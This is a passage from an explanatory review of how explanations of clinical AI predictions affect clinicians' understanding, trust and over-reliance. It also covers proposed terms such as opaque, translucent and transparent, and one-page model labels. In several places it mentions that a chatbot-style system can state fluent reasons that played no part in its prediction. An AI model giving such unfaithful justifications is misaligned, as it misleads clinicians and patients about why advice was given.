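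Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*. They gave 94 members of the public and 69 medical students invented cases, each with a cancer risk from QCancer, a British prediction tool. Some cases came with a SHAP chart and others with a simpler explanation, which shows how much the predicted risk changes when one feature is reset to a healthy baseline value and the rest stay the same. Participants saw the simpler explanation either as a chart or as sentences, for example that difficulty swallowing had raised the risk by about 31%.

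Most participants could name the most important feature, with 86% of the students and 72% of the public getting it right for at least three of their four cases. Participants then chose which of four descriptions explained what the percentages meant. For SHAP, both groups did about as well as chance, which was 25%. For the simpler method, only the students clearly did better than chance, with an estimated 39% correct.

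So people can see which bar is longest without knowing what its length means. This may be why Watson and colleagues found near-perfect interpretation and Rago and colleagues did not.

The simpler method's percentages are also easy to misread. One invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker, had a predicted risk of 31.9%, but the percentages for the five features that raised it added up to about 111%. Each percentage is the effect of removing one feature while all the others remain, so the effects overlap and can't be read as portions of the risk.

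The format of the explanation seemed to matter more than the method. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their own understanding at 5.6 for SHAP charts and 6.6 for the simpler method in sentences, and the students rated theirs at 6.2 and 6.7. When the simpler method also came as a chart, it had no significant advantage over SHAP in either group. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in sentences, because they could not find a short wording faithful to the method, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of format and method. The trust ratings were less consistent across the groups. The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP charts, while the students trusted the simpler charts more.

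### Actionability and agreement

An explanation can be easy to understand without helping the user make a decision. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about these two qualities separately. They define understandability as how easily a user can intuitively grasp an explanation, and actionability as how far it enables the user to make an informed decision or take appropriate action in the case at hand.

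Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, half from infectious diseases and half from emergency medicine, looked at the records of real COVID-19 patients. Two models predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. One was an ensemble of decision trees, explained post hoc by a SHAP chart and a small decision tree built for each patient. The other was a Bayesian network, which links features by probabilities and which Bergomi and colleagues consider explainable by design.

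The clinicians gave the Bayesian network, the model that was explainable by design, the lowest ratings for both understandability and actionability. They preferred SHAP in 58% of cases. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training video may not have explained the network well enough. The emergency specialists were more divided than the other clinicians, choosing SHAP 44% of the time and the small tree 36%. One of them liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

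Ratings for understandability and actionability usually rose together. But among the emergency specialists, the correlation for the small tree was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Some of them apparently found the tree easy to understand but hard to act on, or the reverse.

The clinicians also said whether they agreed with each prediction. Two clinicians judged each of the 50 cases, and they agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 judgments, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with a wrong one in at least 36 of the other 50 judgments. The two clinicians who had said they were skeptical of AI agreed 90% of the time, and the three who were familiar with AI agreed between 70% and 80% of the time.

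This looks like severe over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. But a prediction counted as "wrong" here if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients may have been borderline cases. Bergomi and colleagues also showed each clinician the five correct predictions first so that early errors would not put them off, but clinicians may have learned to trust the system as a result. Every prediction came with explanations, so we cannot tell from this study whether the clinicians would have agreed less without them.

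### Is accepting advice the same as judging well?

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested a system's advice on 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made a decision about an invented patient, saw the advice and decided again. The advice was a result with no explanation, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation.

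The study measured acceptance by the weight that clinicians gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (first decision − final decision) / (first decision − advice)

Suppose a doctor plans to order four units of blood, the system recommends two, and the doctor settles on three. The weight is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

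| What clinicians saw | Weight on advice, senior doctors | Weight on advice, residents | Weight on advice, surgical departments | Usability, all clinicians (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 60 |
| Result and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 69 |
| Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 73 |

Trust rose in the same order as usability. The clinical interpretation scored best on nearly every measure, although in surgical departments the differences in how much weight clinicians gave the advice were small enough to be due to chance. The extra material did not seem to burden anyone, as average agreement that the system was "unnecessarily complex" stayed at about 2 out of 5 for all three versions.

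These results don't show that the clinicians made better decisions. The doctor who moved from four units to three has a weight on advice of 0.5 whether the change was right because the patient needed two or wrong because the patient needed four. If a vendor added a convincing clinical interpretation to bad advice, weight on advice could rise while patients received worse care.

A clinical interpretation may give good medical reasons that played no part in the model's calculation. The ISO/IEC draft calls this a justification rather than a rationale. Clinicians may well find a justification more useful than a list of SHAP values, but it only tells them why someone might give this advice and doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

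### Why averages can mislead

Researchers need cases with a known answer to judge whether it was wise to follow a model's advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used ultrasound images of fetal heads from pregnancies of known length. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the length of the pregnancy from each of 65 images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images that the model had learned from.

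On average, the clinicians were off by 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, but that improvement could have been due to chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimate, as in the apartment-price experiments.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Six of the ten clinicians did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, and four did worse. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the two who improved most said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding. Another lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations, stopped viewing its predictions, and did 4.4 days worse. The clinician whose performance worsened most did not criticize the explanations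 and described them as "interesting".

Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these facts to decide which staff should see the explanations. But the clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who had improved.

Nicolson and colleagues also defined over-reliance for numerical estimates. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and a clinician first estimates 28. If the model estimates 25 and the clinician moves to 27, that is over-reliance, because the model was further from the truth than the clinician. If the model estimates 29 and the clinician stays at 28, that is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician moves towards a better estimate or does not move towards a worse one.

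By this definition, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, under-reliance (ignoring good advice) was more than twice as common as over-reliance (following bad advice). Under-reliance can be the bigger problem when a model is much more accurate than the people using it.

The task was unusual, because sonographers normally measure a fetal head instead of judging the fetus's age by eye. The explanations always came in the third round, so some of the changes may be due to practice or fatigue. The study had ten participants, so it can show that people respond differently but not how common each response would be among other clinicians.

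### When two explanations disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This can happen even when both methods work properly, because they measure different things. System A, the three-feature score, gives a patient with fast breathing and high lactate a risk of 10.9%. SHAP attributes 5.2 percentage points of this to lactate. The simpler method tested by Rago and colleagues would attribute 7.0, because the risk falls to 3.9% if lactate is normal and nothing else changes.

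Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they would make of conflicting explanations. The clinicians saw a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, it showed the top three factors behind the alert according to each of two methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

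The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. If a nurse would check on the patient after seeing either explanation, it may not matter which is better. One doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads clinicians to the same conclusion, but added that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain".

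This tolerance may not extend to decisions about treatment. Suppose one method attributes a patient's risk to lactate and another to kidney function. Both are reasons to examine the patient, but they might lead a doctor to order different tests. Rahman and colleagues used only correct alerts, so the interviews cannot show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert.

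The participants thought junior staff would need explanations most, and experienced staff would rely on them less as they got used to a tool. Behavioral experiments do not clearly support this. In Pavia, the more experienced clinicians tended to agree with the predictions more often, although the group was very small.

### Earlier experiments

Before most of this work, several experiments had compared advice with and without explanations and found little difference. Rago and colleagues describe two studies of British general practitioners who used the QCancer algorithm. In the first, seeing the algorithm's estimate changed the doctors' inclination to refer the patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3% of cases. In the second, showing the doctors a chart of the features' weights did not make them trust the algorithm more or follow it more.

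*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) had 86 intensive care doctors each prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors had no help for some patients. For others, they saw the doses colleagues had chosen, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI doses with a chart of the most important features.

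Compared with prescriptions made without help, the AI recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 milliliters an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85. Both shifts were significant, but the explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. The experiment could not show whether the new doses were better, because doctors have no agreed standard for the right dose in sepsis.

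In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same group then used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. A large screen showed either safe or deliberately dangerous advice, together with four kinds of explanation. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, one would expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice is dangerous.

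The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was dangerous, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. But nearly all of the increase went to the advice itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with dangerous advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect. The explanations were identical for safe and dangerous advice, so they may have contained nothing that would have exposed the danger.

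*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) found the clearest gap between trust and behavior. Thirty-two doctors in Vienna estimated the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients, as if the hospital were running out of intensive care beds. The doctors believed two AI systems were advising them, only one of which came with explanations. In fact, both gave the same advice, and the researchers had generated the values in the explanations at random.

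The typical weight on advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, not a significant difference. In 30% of cases the doctors did not change their estimate, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to the advice. Months later, the doctors who remembered how much they had trusted each system gave the unexplained one 4 out of 10 and the explained one 7, even though the explanation was meaningless and they had followed the advice no more closely with it. Some of them had, however, questioned parts of the explanation.

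### The white box paradox

A persuasive explanation can make people trust wrong advice. Bergomi and colleagues call this the "white box paradox", a term they borrow from work by Federico Cabitza and others. Explanations are partly meant to help users catch errors, but they may make them harder to notice. "White box" is a loose label, because the model being explained is often a black box, as in System D.

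An explanation can have this effect even if it is faithful to the model. Suppose a laboratory error doubles a patient's lactate reading, and System D's chart correctly shows that lactate raised the prediction. Doctors know that high lactate is a bad sign, so the chart makes the false prediction look medically sensible. The same chart would help a nurse who already suspected the reading, because it shows that the prediction relies on that reading.

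To test the paradox properly, a study must give clinicians wrong advice both with and without explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, did this in a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which color the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

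On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference could be due to chance, so the heatmaps didn't reliably protect the clinicians, but they didn't reduce accuracy further either.

Other studies found similar results. Nagendran and colleagues' paper on prescribing cites an experiment with antidepressants in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes two more studies. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on incorrect advice. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made the diagnoses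 less accurate than the simplest version of the system did.

There is therefore good evidence that common explanations often fail to protect clinicians from wrong advice. There is weaker evidence for the paradox itself, in which the explanation causes the misplaced trust. The Vienna doctors' decisions do not fit the paradox, although their recollections do.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. In workshops, clinicians, regulators and data scientists compared ways of explaining predictions of heart attacks. The group also considered a pilot study of clinicians making diagnoses, in which explanations of individual predictions increased trust and accuracy overall, but the clinicians also over-relied on the AI's suggestions. Both can happen because,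 if a model is usually right, people who follow it more often will be right more often on average but will also repeat more of its mistakes. The group recommended training for the people who use such systems.

These experiments mostly tested charts, heatmaps and example images, so they provide little evidence about System E, the chatbot that writes a paragraph of reasons. In the experiment by Rago and colleagues, people felt they understood sentences better than SHAP charts. A fluent paragraph might therefore persuade a nurse more than System D's bars, whether or not the 11% is right.

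### Counting positive studies

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging systems. They counted how many found a positive effect, using only those that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 |
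| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 |

The third row counts studies, so a tiny study has the same weight as a large one. A vendor could still quote it as evidence that explanations improve diagnosis in two studies out of three. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% as being at high risk of bias. The largest study overall had 118 participants, who were not experts.

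Better decisions may also be due to the AI's advice rather than the explanation. In one of the studies the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The extra 0.8 points from the heatmap were not statistically significant. When the heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

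In the trust row, the review counts an increase in trust as positive, but more trust is only good if the system deserves it. The actionability row is based largely on clinicians' ratings of how useful an explanation seemed, but the Pavia clinicians rated SHAP well even though they agreed with most of the wrong predictions.

The two positive safety results came from systems that made clinicians compare possibilities. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The clinicians whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed in Toronto did not want past cases for urgent work, so the explanations that protect people best may not be the ones clinicians ask for. The two studies with positive results had only 10 and 16 participants, so their findings are suggestive but not conclusive.

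Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors treating patients with possible COVID-19 saw an AI system's reading of chest X-rays, with heatmaps. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three medical centers, reported significantly better diagnoses. The studies differed in their systems, specialties and explanations, so nobody can tell which of these explains the different results.

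The reviewers also found that studies measured what clinicians thought or did, but not what happened to patients. Better readings of test scans do not necessarily help patients, because a patient gains nothing from an extra correct diagnosis if a colleague would have made it the same afternoon or if it does not change the treatment.

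## Would other words serve users better?

Some researchers have proposed new words for what a user sees on the screen, and others have written stricter definitions of the existing ones. Hospitals and software companies have also tried putting the main facts about a model on a one-page label, so that users rely less on any single word.

### Transparent, translucent and opaque

A team from the anesthesiology and radiology departments at the University of Alabama at Birmingham designed a set of terms for clinicians. Melvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Medicine*, complain that clinicians have to sift through "a deluge of technical and marketing terms" to find out which products are useful. They say that "black box", "white box", "explainable" and similar terms mostly describe an algorithm's complexity from a technical point of view. Their three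 replacements describe what the end user receives along with a prediction:

- An opaque system meets at least one of three conditions. It uses its parameters (such as weights) in a non-linear way that takes advanced analysis outside the product to understand, it has too many parameters for a person to interpret unaided, or it gives no indication of the reason for a prediction.
- A translucent system would otherwise be opaque, but gives the user some non-specific help in understanding possible reasons. It might list the factors it considered, rank them by importance or plot their curves.
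- A transparent system has linear parameters, or fairly few of them, and shows the user how much each feature influences the output. A system also counts as transparent if it indicates the specific rationale for a prediction, or if the user can easily verify the prediction on the spot with information the system provides.

Suppose a clinician wants to predict a patient's future glucose level. An opaque system is enough if the clinician only needs the number. If the clinician also wants to know which factors went into the prediction, the system must be translucent, and if they want to know exactly how much each factor contributed for each patient, it must be transparent. Melvin and colleagues imagine a developer asking what the clinician needs to know before building anything, because the answer limits which kinds of model are suitable.

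Their other example is a system that predicts a diabetes diagnosis from weight, age and diet. It is translucent if it shows the user that it uses these three factors, and transparent if it also shows their relative weights.

The two examples set different standards for "transparent". The diabetes system has to give weights, which may be the same for everyone, while the glucose system has to give amounts for each patient. With System A, the three-feature score, a nurse can work out the amounts from the weights. But in an ensemble of 500 trees, the average importance of lactate is a poor guide to how much it contributed to one patient's prediction.

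Melvin and colleagues also compare their terms with the old ones. "Opaque" is close to "black box", but it depends on what the user knows or sees, so a glass-box model would still be opaque if the vendor hid its workings from the user. "Translucent" covers products that apply an explainable AI method to a trained model and show the result to the user. They do not name an equivalent for "transparent", but associate it with models like logistic regression, so "glass box" and "interpretable" come closest.

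### Twelve devices

To try out their terms, Melvin and colleagues used an online database of FDA-authorized medical AI products, which then had 70 entries. They judged 22 useful in perioperative medicine, the care of patients before, during and after surgery. They found publications about 12 of these and graded them.

| Product | What it does | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biovitals Analytics Engine | Detects an abnormality in the heart's electrical cycle | Opaque | Neural network with too many weights to follow |
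| RhythmAnalytics | Classifies heart rhythms | Opaque | Same |
| Guardian Connect | Warns of high or low glucose | Opaque | Predictive alerts give no reason |
| eMurmur ID | Judges whether heart murmurs are harmful | Translucent | Shows the phases of the heartbeat it considered |
| physIQ module | Detects changes from a patient's own baseline | Translucent | Shows the signals behind its index |
| DreaMed | Recommends insulin doses | Translucent | Reports important features |
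| ECG App | Detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with a watch | Transparent | Shows an annotated signal |
| FibriCheck | Detects atrial fibrillation with a smartphone | Transparent | Shows an annotated signal |
| Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature | Notifies users of an irregular rhythm | Transparent | Uses "if… then…" rules |
| WAVE Clinical Platform | Monitors vital signs | Transparent | Gives the reason for each alert |
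| EchoMD | Measures how well the heart pumps | Transparent | The user can see whether the ultrasound probe is in the right place |
| Caption Guidance | Helps users take ultrasound images of the heart | Transparent | Same |

Looking at Guardian Connect's screen reveals a difference between its two kinds of alert that a buyer would miss by asking only whether the product is a black box. One alert tells the user that glucose has crossed a threshold, and Melvin and colleagues consider it transparent because the user can see why it went off. The other predicts that glucose will leave the chosen range within the next 10 to 60 minutes. According to the user guide, a formula produces these predictions, but the alert gives only its own name, so Melvin and colleagues graded the system opaque.

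The grades for the heart rhythm apps are harder to defend. Melvin and colleagues call a waveform shown next to a predicted label translucent because it gives no specific reason, yet they call ECG App and FibriCheck transparent for showing annotated signals next to their predictions. The annotated signals might meet the condition about verification, since a cardiologist can check the diagnosis against them, but a cardiologist could do that with many plain waveforms too. Most people who wear a smartwatch cannot read a heart tracing.

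The graders rated the Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature transparent because it uses explicit rules, but they didn't mention whether the user sees those rules. They didn't give Guardian Connect the same grade, though it uses a formula. They graded EchoMD on whether the user can tell that the probe is in the right place, but knowing that doesn't help a doctor understand why the software calculated a particular value for how well the heart pumps.

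Some of these problems may come from the method. The scheme is about what users see, but the team relied heavily on publications to assign grades, and it left ten of the 22 relevant products ungraded because it found no publication about them. A reviewer with access to the products could have graded all 22.

### The scheme applied to the five systems

| System | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A (open score) | Transparent | Few parameters, with the weights on the screen |
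| B (secret score) | Opaque | No reason given |
| C (500 trees) | Opaque | Meets all three conditions |
| D (C with a chart) | Translucent or transparent | Uses an explanation method, but gives amounts for each patient |
| E (chatbot) | Possibly transparent | States a rationale, whether or not it is true |

System B is labelled opaque although it is as simple as System A. The label is right for the nurse, because the screens of System B and System C both show only "11%". It is less helpful to a hospital manager negotiating with the vendors, who needs to know that System B would become transparent if its screen showed four numbers. Melvin and colleagues acknowledge that some products would change grade if their owners released the details. But the details might have to appear with the prediction, since a user guide wasn't enough for Guardian Connect.

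System D fits two grades, translucent and transparent. Melvin and colleagues call a product translucent if it shows users the output of an explanation method, as System D does with SHAP. Its chart also gives the points that lactate, breathing and age contributed for this patient, as a transparent system must in the glucose example.

Neither "transparent" nor "translucent" describes System D well. Calling it transparent would put it in the same grade as System A, although a nurse can check System A's arithmetic with a calculator and can't check System D's. Calling it translucent would put it in the same grade as a product that only lists "lactate, breathing, age". A nurse also couldn't tell from either grade that the chart leaves out 297 features.

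System E could count as transparent because its paragraph gives reasons for the 11%, and the criteria do not require those reasons to be the ones that produced the prediction. This was probably not a pressing concern when the article appeared in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Requiring the true reasons would fix the definition, but it would remove the scheme's main attraction, because nobody could then grade System E by looking at the screen.

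Melvin and colleagues say their terms do not describe an algorithm's underlying mathematics. However, two of the three conditions for "opaque" concern the number of parameters and whether they are non-linear. The scheme would be more consistent if it dropped those two conditions and graded models only on what the user receives. System D would still need a ruling, but reviewers would no longer have to know how a model works before grading it.

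### Is the scheme an improvement?

The scheme does separate systems that users experience differently. Rudin's "black box" covers both System C and System D because both contain the same model, but a nurse learns more from a chart than from a percentage alone. A clinician who asks for a translucent system also tells the developer more than one who asks for "explainable AI". An opaque system is not always a bad choice, since Melvin and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter most in high-risk situations.

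There is some evidence that clinicians want a middle category. *Two sides of the same algorithm*, a 2026 study of software that assesses embryos, asked fertility professionals about opaque and transparent models. Most preferred transparent ones, though some liked the idea that an opaque model might discover something new. One participant did not think a model had to be "completely transparent" but said a black box "isn't going to work". "Translucent" could be a name for what that person wanted.

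The words already have other meanings, though. The ISO/IEC specification defines an opaque box as one whose decision process is not in an intelligible form, so System D is opaque and System B is not. Under Melvin and colleagues' criteria, System B is opaque and System D is not. Regulators use "transparent" for systems that come with clear information about their purpose and performance, which System C could have without showing any reasons.

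"Translucent" is less common, but it too has other meanings. Hulsen's 2023 review of explainable AI in healthcare has a heading about progress from a black box to a "(Translucent) Glass Box". For Melvin and colleagues, a translucent system is usually a black box with an explanation added.

Melvin and colleagues report no test with clinicians, so nobody knows whether clinicians would understand the words as intended. They also give no figures on how often different people would assign the same grade. A hospital could find out by giving nurses and developers the criteria and the screens of ten products, then comparing the grades they assign. The heart rhythm apps and System D suggest that the two groups would often disagree.

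Melvin and colleagues put their examples in a public database, which they intended to update as the FDA authorized more products, and suggested a longer review of common algorithms as the next step. Other researchers do not appear to have adopted the scheme or published criticism of it. This lack of response is weak evidence about the scheme's quality, but it cannot serve as a shared vocabulary until other people use it.

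### Stricter definitions and design principles

Another 2022 proposal, an abstract in the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*, keeps the old words and gives each one a question to answer. Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues, in *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, propose these definitions for health research:

- Transparency answers "what is in the model?" It requires enough information about how the model was developed, which variables it includes and why, and where people have trained, tested and used it.
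- Explainability answers "how does the model work?" It requires that people can give a technical account of how the algorithm computes a particular output.
- Interpretability answers "why does the model work this way?" It requires knowledge of the context and of what the variables mean and how they are related.

A model must be transparent to be explainable, and it must be both to be interpretable. This order makes the definitions easier to use than most, because a reader can check for each property in turn and stop at the first one the model lacks.

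System A shows its weights on the screen, but it fails the first question until its vendor describes how it developed the score. System C would pass if it came with a thorough manual. By Melvin and colleagues' criteria, System A is transparent and System C is opaque, so two groups that tried to end the confusion in the same year reached opposite results.

Tomova and colleagues warn that people often read a real-world meaning into prediction models that are only transparent and explainable. The HIV clinicians who took a feature's share as the amount of risk they could remove made this kind of mistake. On their account, full interpretability requires causal knowledge, so hardly any prediction model, even among the simple ones that Rudin calls interpretable, would qualify from its formula alone.

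The abstract also appears to mix up its own terms. It calls explainability a limited form of understanding, defines interpretability, and then calls "explainability" a richer form. If specialists can confuse the words in a text written to distinguish them, busy clinicians probably will too.

In 2019 Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist who works on medical AI, and his colleagues proposed the word "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context of use. They modeled it on "usability", which engineers measure by watching or questioning users. In their view, explainability is a property of a system, while causability depends on what a person gets from the explanation.

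Causability is the right thing to measure if the aim is to help clinicians. The group's questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, asks people to rate ten statements, such as whether they understood the explanations in the context of their work. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. The data scientists, for example, felt sure of charts they had misread, so System E's fluent paragraph could score very well. Readers could also easily mistake "causability" for "causality" and think a high score means the model has found the causes of an illness.

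Bakumenko and colleagues wrote their 2025 design principles for developers preparing a system for its first trial with clinicians. The first principle, Transparent Design, is to explain individual predictions, document how the whole system works, and check the explanations. Developers might check an explanation by removing a feature it identifies as important and seeing whether the prediction changes, or by comparing the explanations for two nearly identical patients.

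They avoid calling such a system "explainable". In the definition they borrow from Combi and colleagues, an explainable system must also be usable and useful, and a developer cannot establish either without studying users. A vendor who followed this unusually careful labeling could say that System D's chart passed tests of faithfulness, but could not call the system explainable until nurses had used it.

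The second principle, Operable Design, covers things that most of the other vocabularies leave out:

- Calibration means that the percentages match what happens. Of every 100 patients to whom a model gives an 11% risk, about 11 should deteriorate.
- Uncertainty means that the system can tell when it is on weak ground, for instance because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. It may then be better to give no prediction.
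- Robustness means that the system still behaves predictably when conditions change, such as when a laboratory result is missing or a different hospital starts using it.

A nurse needs to know about these whether or not the model is readable. System A could show all its weights and still be badly calibrated, so that 20% of patients with a score of 11% deteriorated. However, Bakumenko and colleagues have not tested the principles with users. "Operable" is also an awkward word in a hospital, where an operable tumor is one that a surgeon can remove.

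### One-page labels

Some developers prefer a label with several facts to a single word, and a question from a meeting shows why. A team had built a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in the hospital, intending it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. According to Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, someone then asked whether staff could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care.

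The model predicted death at any point during the hospital stay, and its training data included patients whose lives intensive care had saved. A patient might therefore have a low score because similar patients usually receive intensive care. Using that score to deny them intensive care would repeat the mistake in the asthma case. The model's fact sheet, in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, warns against using it to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit their care. Calling the model "interpretable" or "transparent" would not have alerted users to this danger, because people can misuse a readable model in the same way.

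Sendak and colleagues, at Duke University, developed the idea into a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, laid out like the labels on food and drugs. Their example, for a model that predicts sepsis, gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates the score, how well it performs, directions for use, and warnings. The label tells clinicians to use the model only in settings where it has been evaluated, and not to use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against letting the score assign treatment automatically.

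The label needs a new version for each hospital that adopts the model, with results from local patients, and a new version whenever the model changes. The word "explainable" would stay the same in every hospital, even if the model worked well in one and badly in another.

Sendak and colleagues also criticize the AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model with a high AUC can still give inaccurate risk percentages, and they say the AUC does not help a clinician who has just received an alert decide what to do.

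### Do clinicians use the labels?

Nobody appears to have measured how often clinicians open these labels, or whether the labels prevent mistakes. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for adoption. They point to "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarize a medicine's benefits and harms, as an instructive example. Researchers have tested those boxes in several randomized trials, while the evidence on model labels comes mostly from interviews.

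*Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) describes interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators, developers and other staff at a large academic medical center. They discussed a label for an imaginary model that predicted serious illness from hepatitis C. They first looked for who had developed the model and who else was using it. They also wanted to know whether experts had reviewed it, what data and evidence it was based on, and whether anyone had tested it on patients like theirs.

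Interviewees who did not develop models said they had neither the time nor the knowledge to judge technical choices, such as the use of a random forest. They relied on institutions they trusted to judge them. This is sensible if the institutions have checked the model, but a well-known hospital may have adopted it because it trusted another institution. In a second set of interviews, ten specialists added that a label should state what the model is for, because a model that limits access to an expensive treatment raises different concerns from one that helps patients get it.

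*Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) compared three documents describing the same model. Eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts were shown a Model Card, a Model Facts label and an example of TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for journal articles. Model Cards were originally meant for communication among developers.

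The participants liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the Model Card least. But they thought the label lacked important information that TRIPOD-AI included, such as how many patients were in the training data and which patients the developers had left out. One clinician preferred TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for use in the clinic. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

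The clinicians wanted performance figures tied to decisions, such as the number of false alarms at the threshold where they would act. One clinician could work out what the usual measures meant each time but "can't immediately say whether it's good or not". Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which participants did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label.

Warnings caused the most disagreement. Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope, or to display a pop-up. Clinicians were divided. Some thought they should judge the scope themselves, since a fit 72-year-old may be more like a younger patient, and others expected people to ignore the pop-ups. Participants also thought clinicians would probably skip or forget disclaimers. They preferred a short summary inside the software they already used, with more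 detail for anyone who wanted it.

Another problem is that a label that seems effective with patients may simply be persuasive. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a 2026 study, tested labels for an AI heart device in two survey experiments. Trust and willingness to use the device increased most when patients were given information about a clinician's oversight, regulatory approval, high performance and the value AI added. Patients gave less weight to whether the developer had validated the device externally or only internally, although external tests are better evidence that it will work in their own hospital.

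*From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, cites research presented at an FDA webcast in January 2026 in which similar facts raised patients' trust by 14% to 19%. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, most participants liked the prototype labels, but a few wanted a clinician to explain the AI in person.

Labels are spreading slowly. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 European study, says that model cards are not yet widely used. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI announced in *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* that 36 health systems and AI companies were moving forward with its version of the card.

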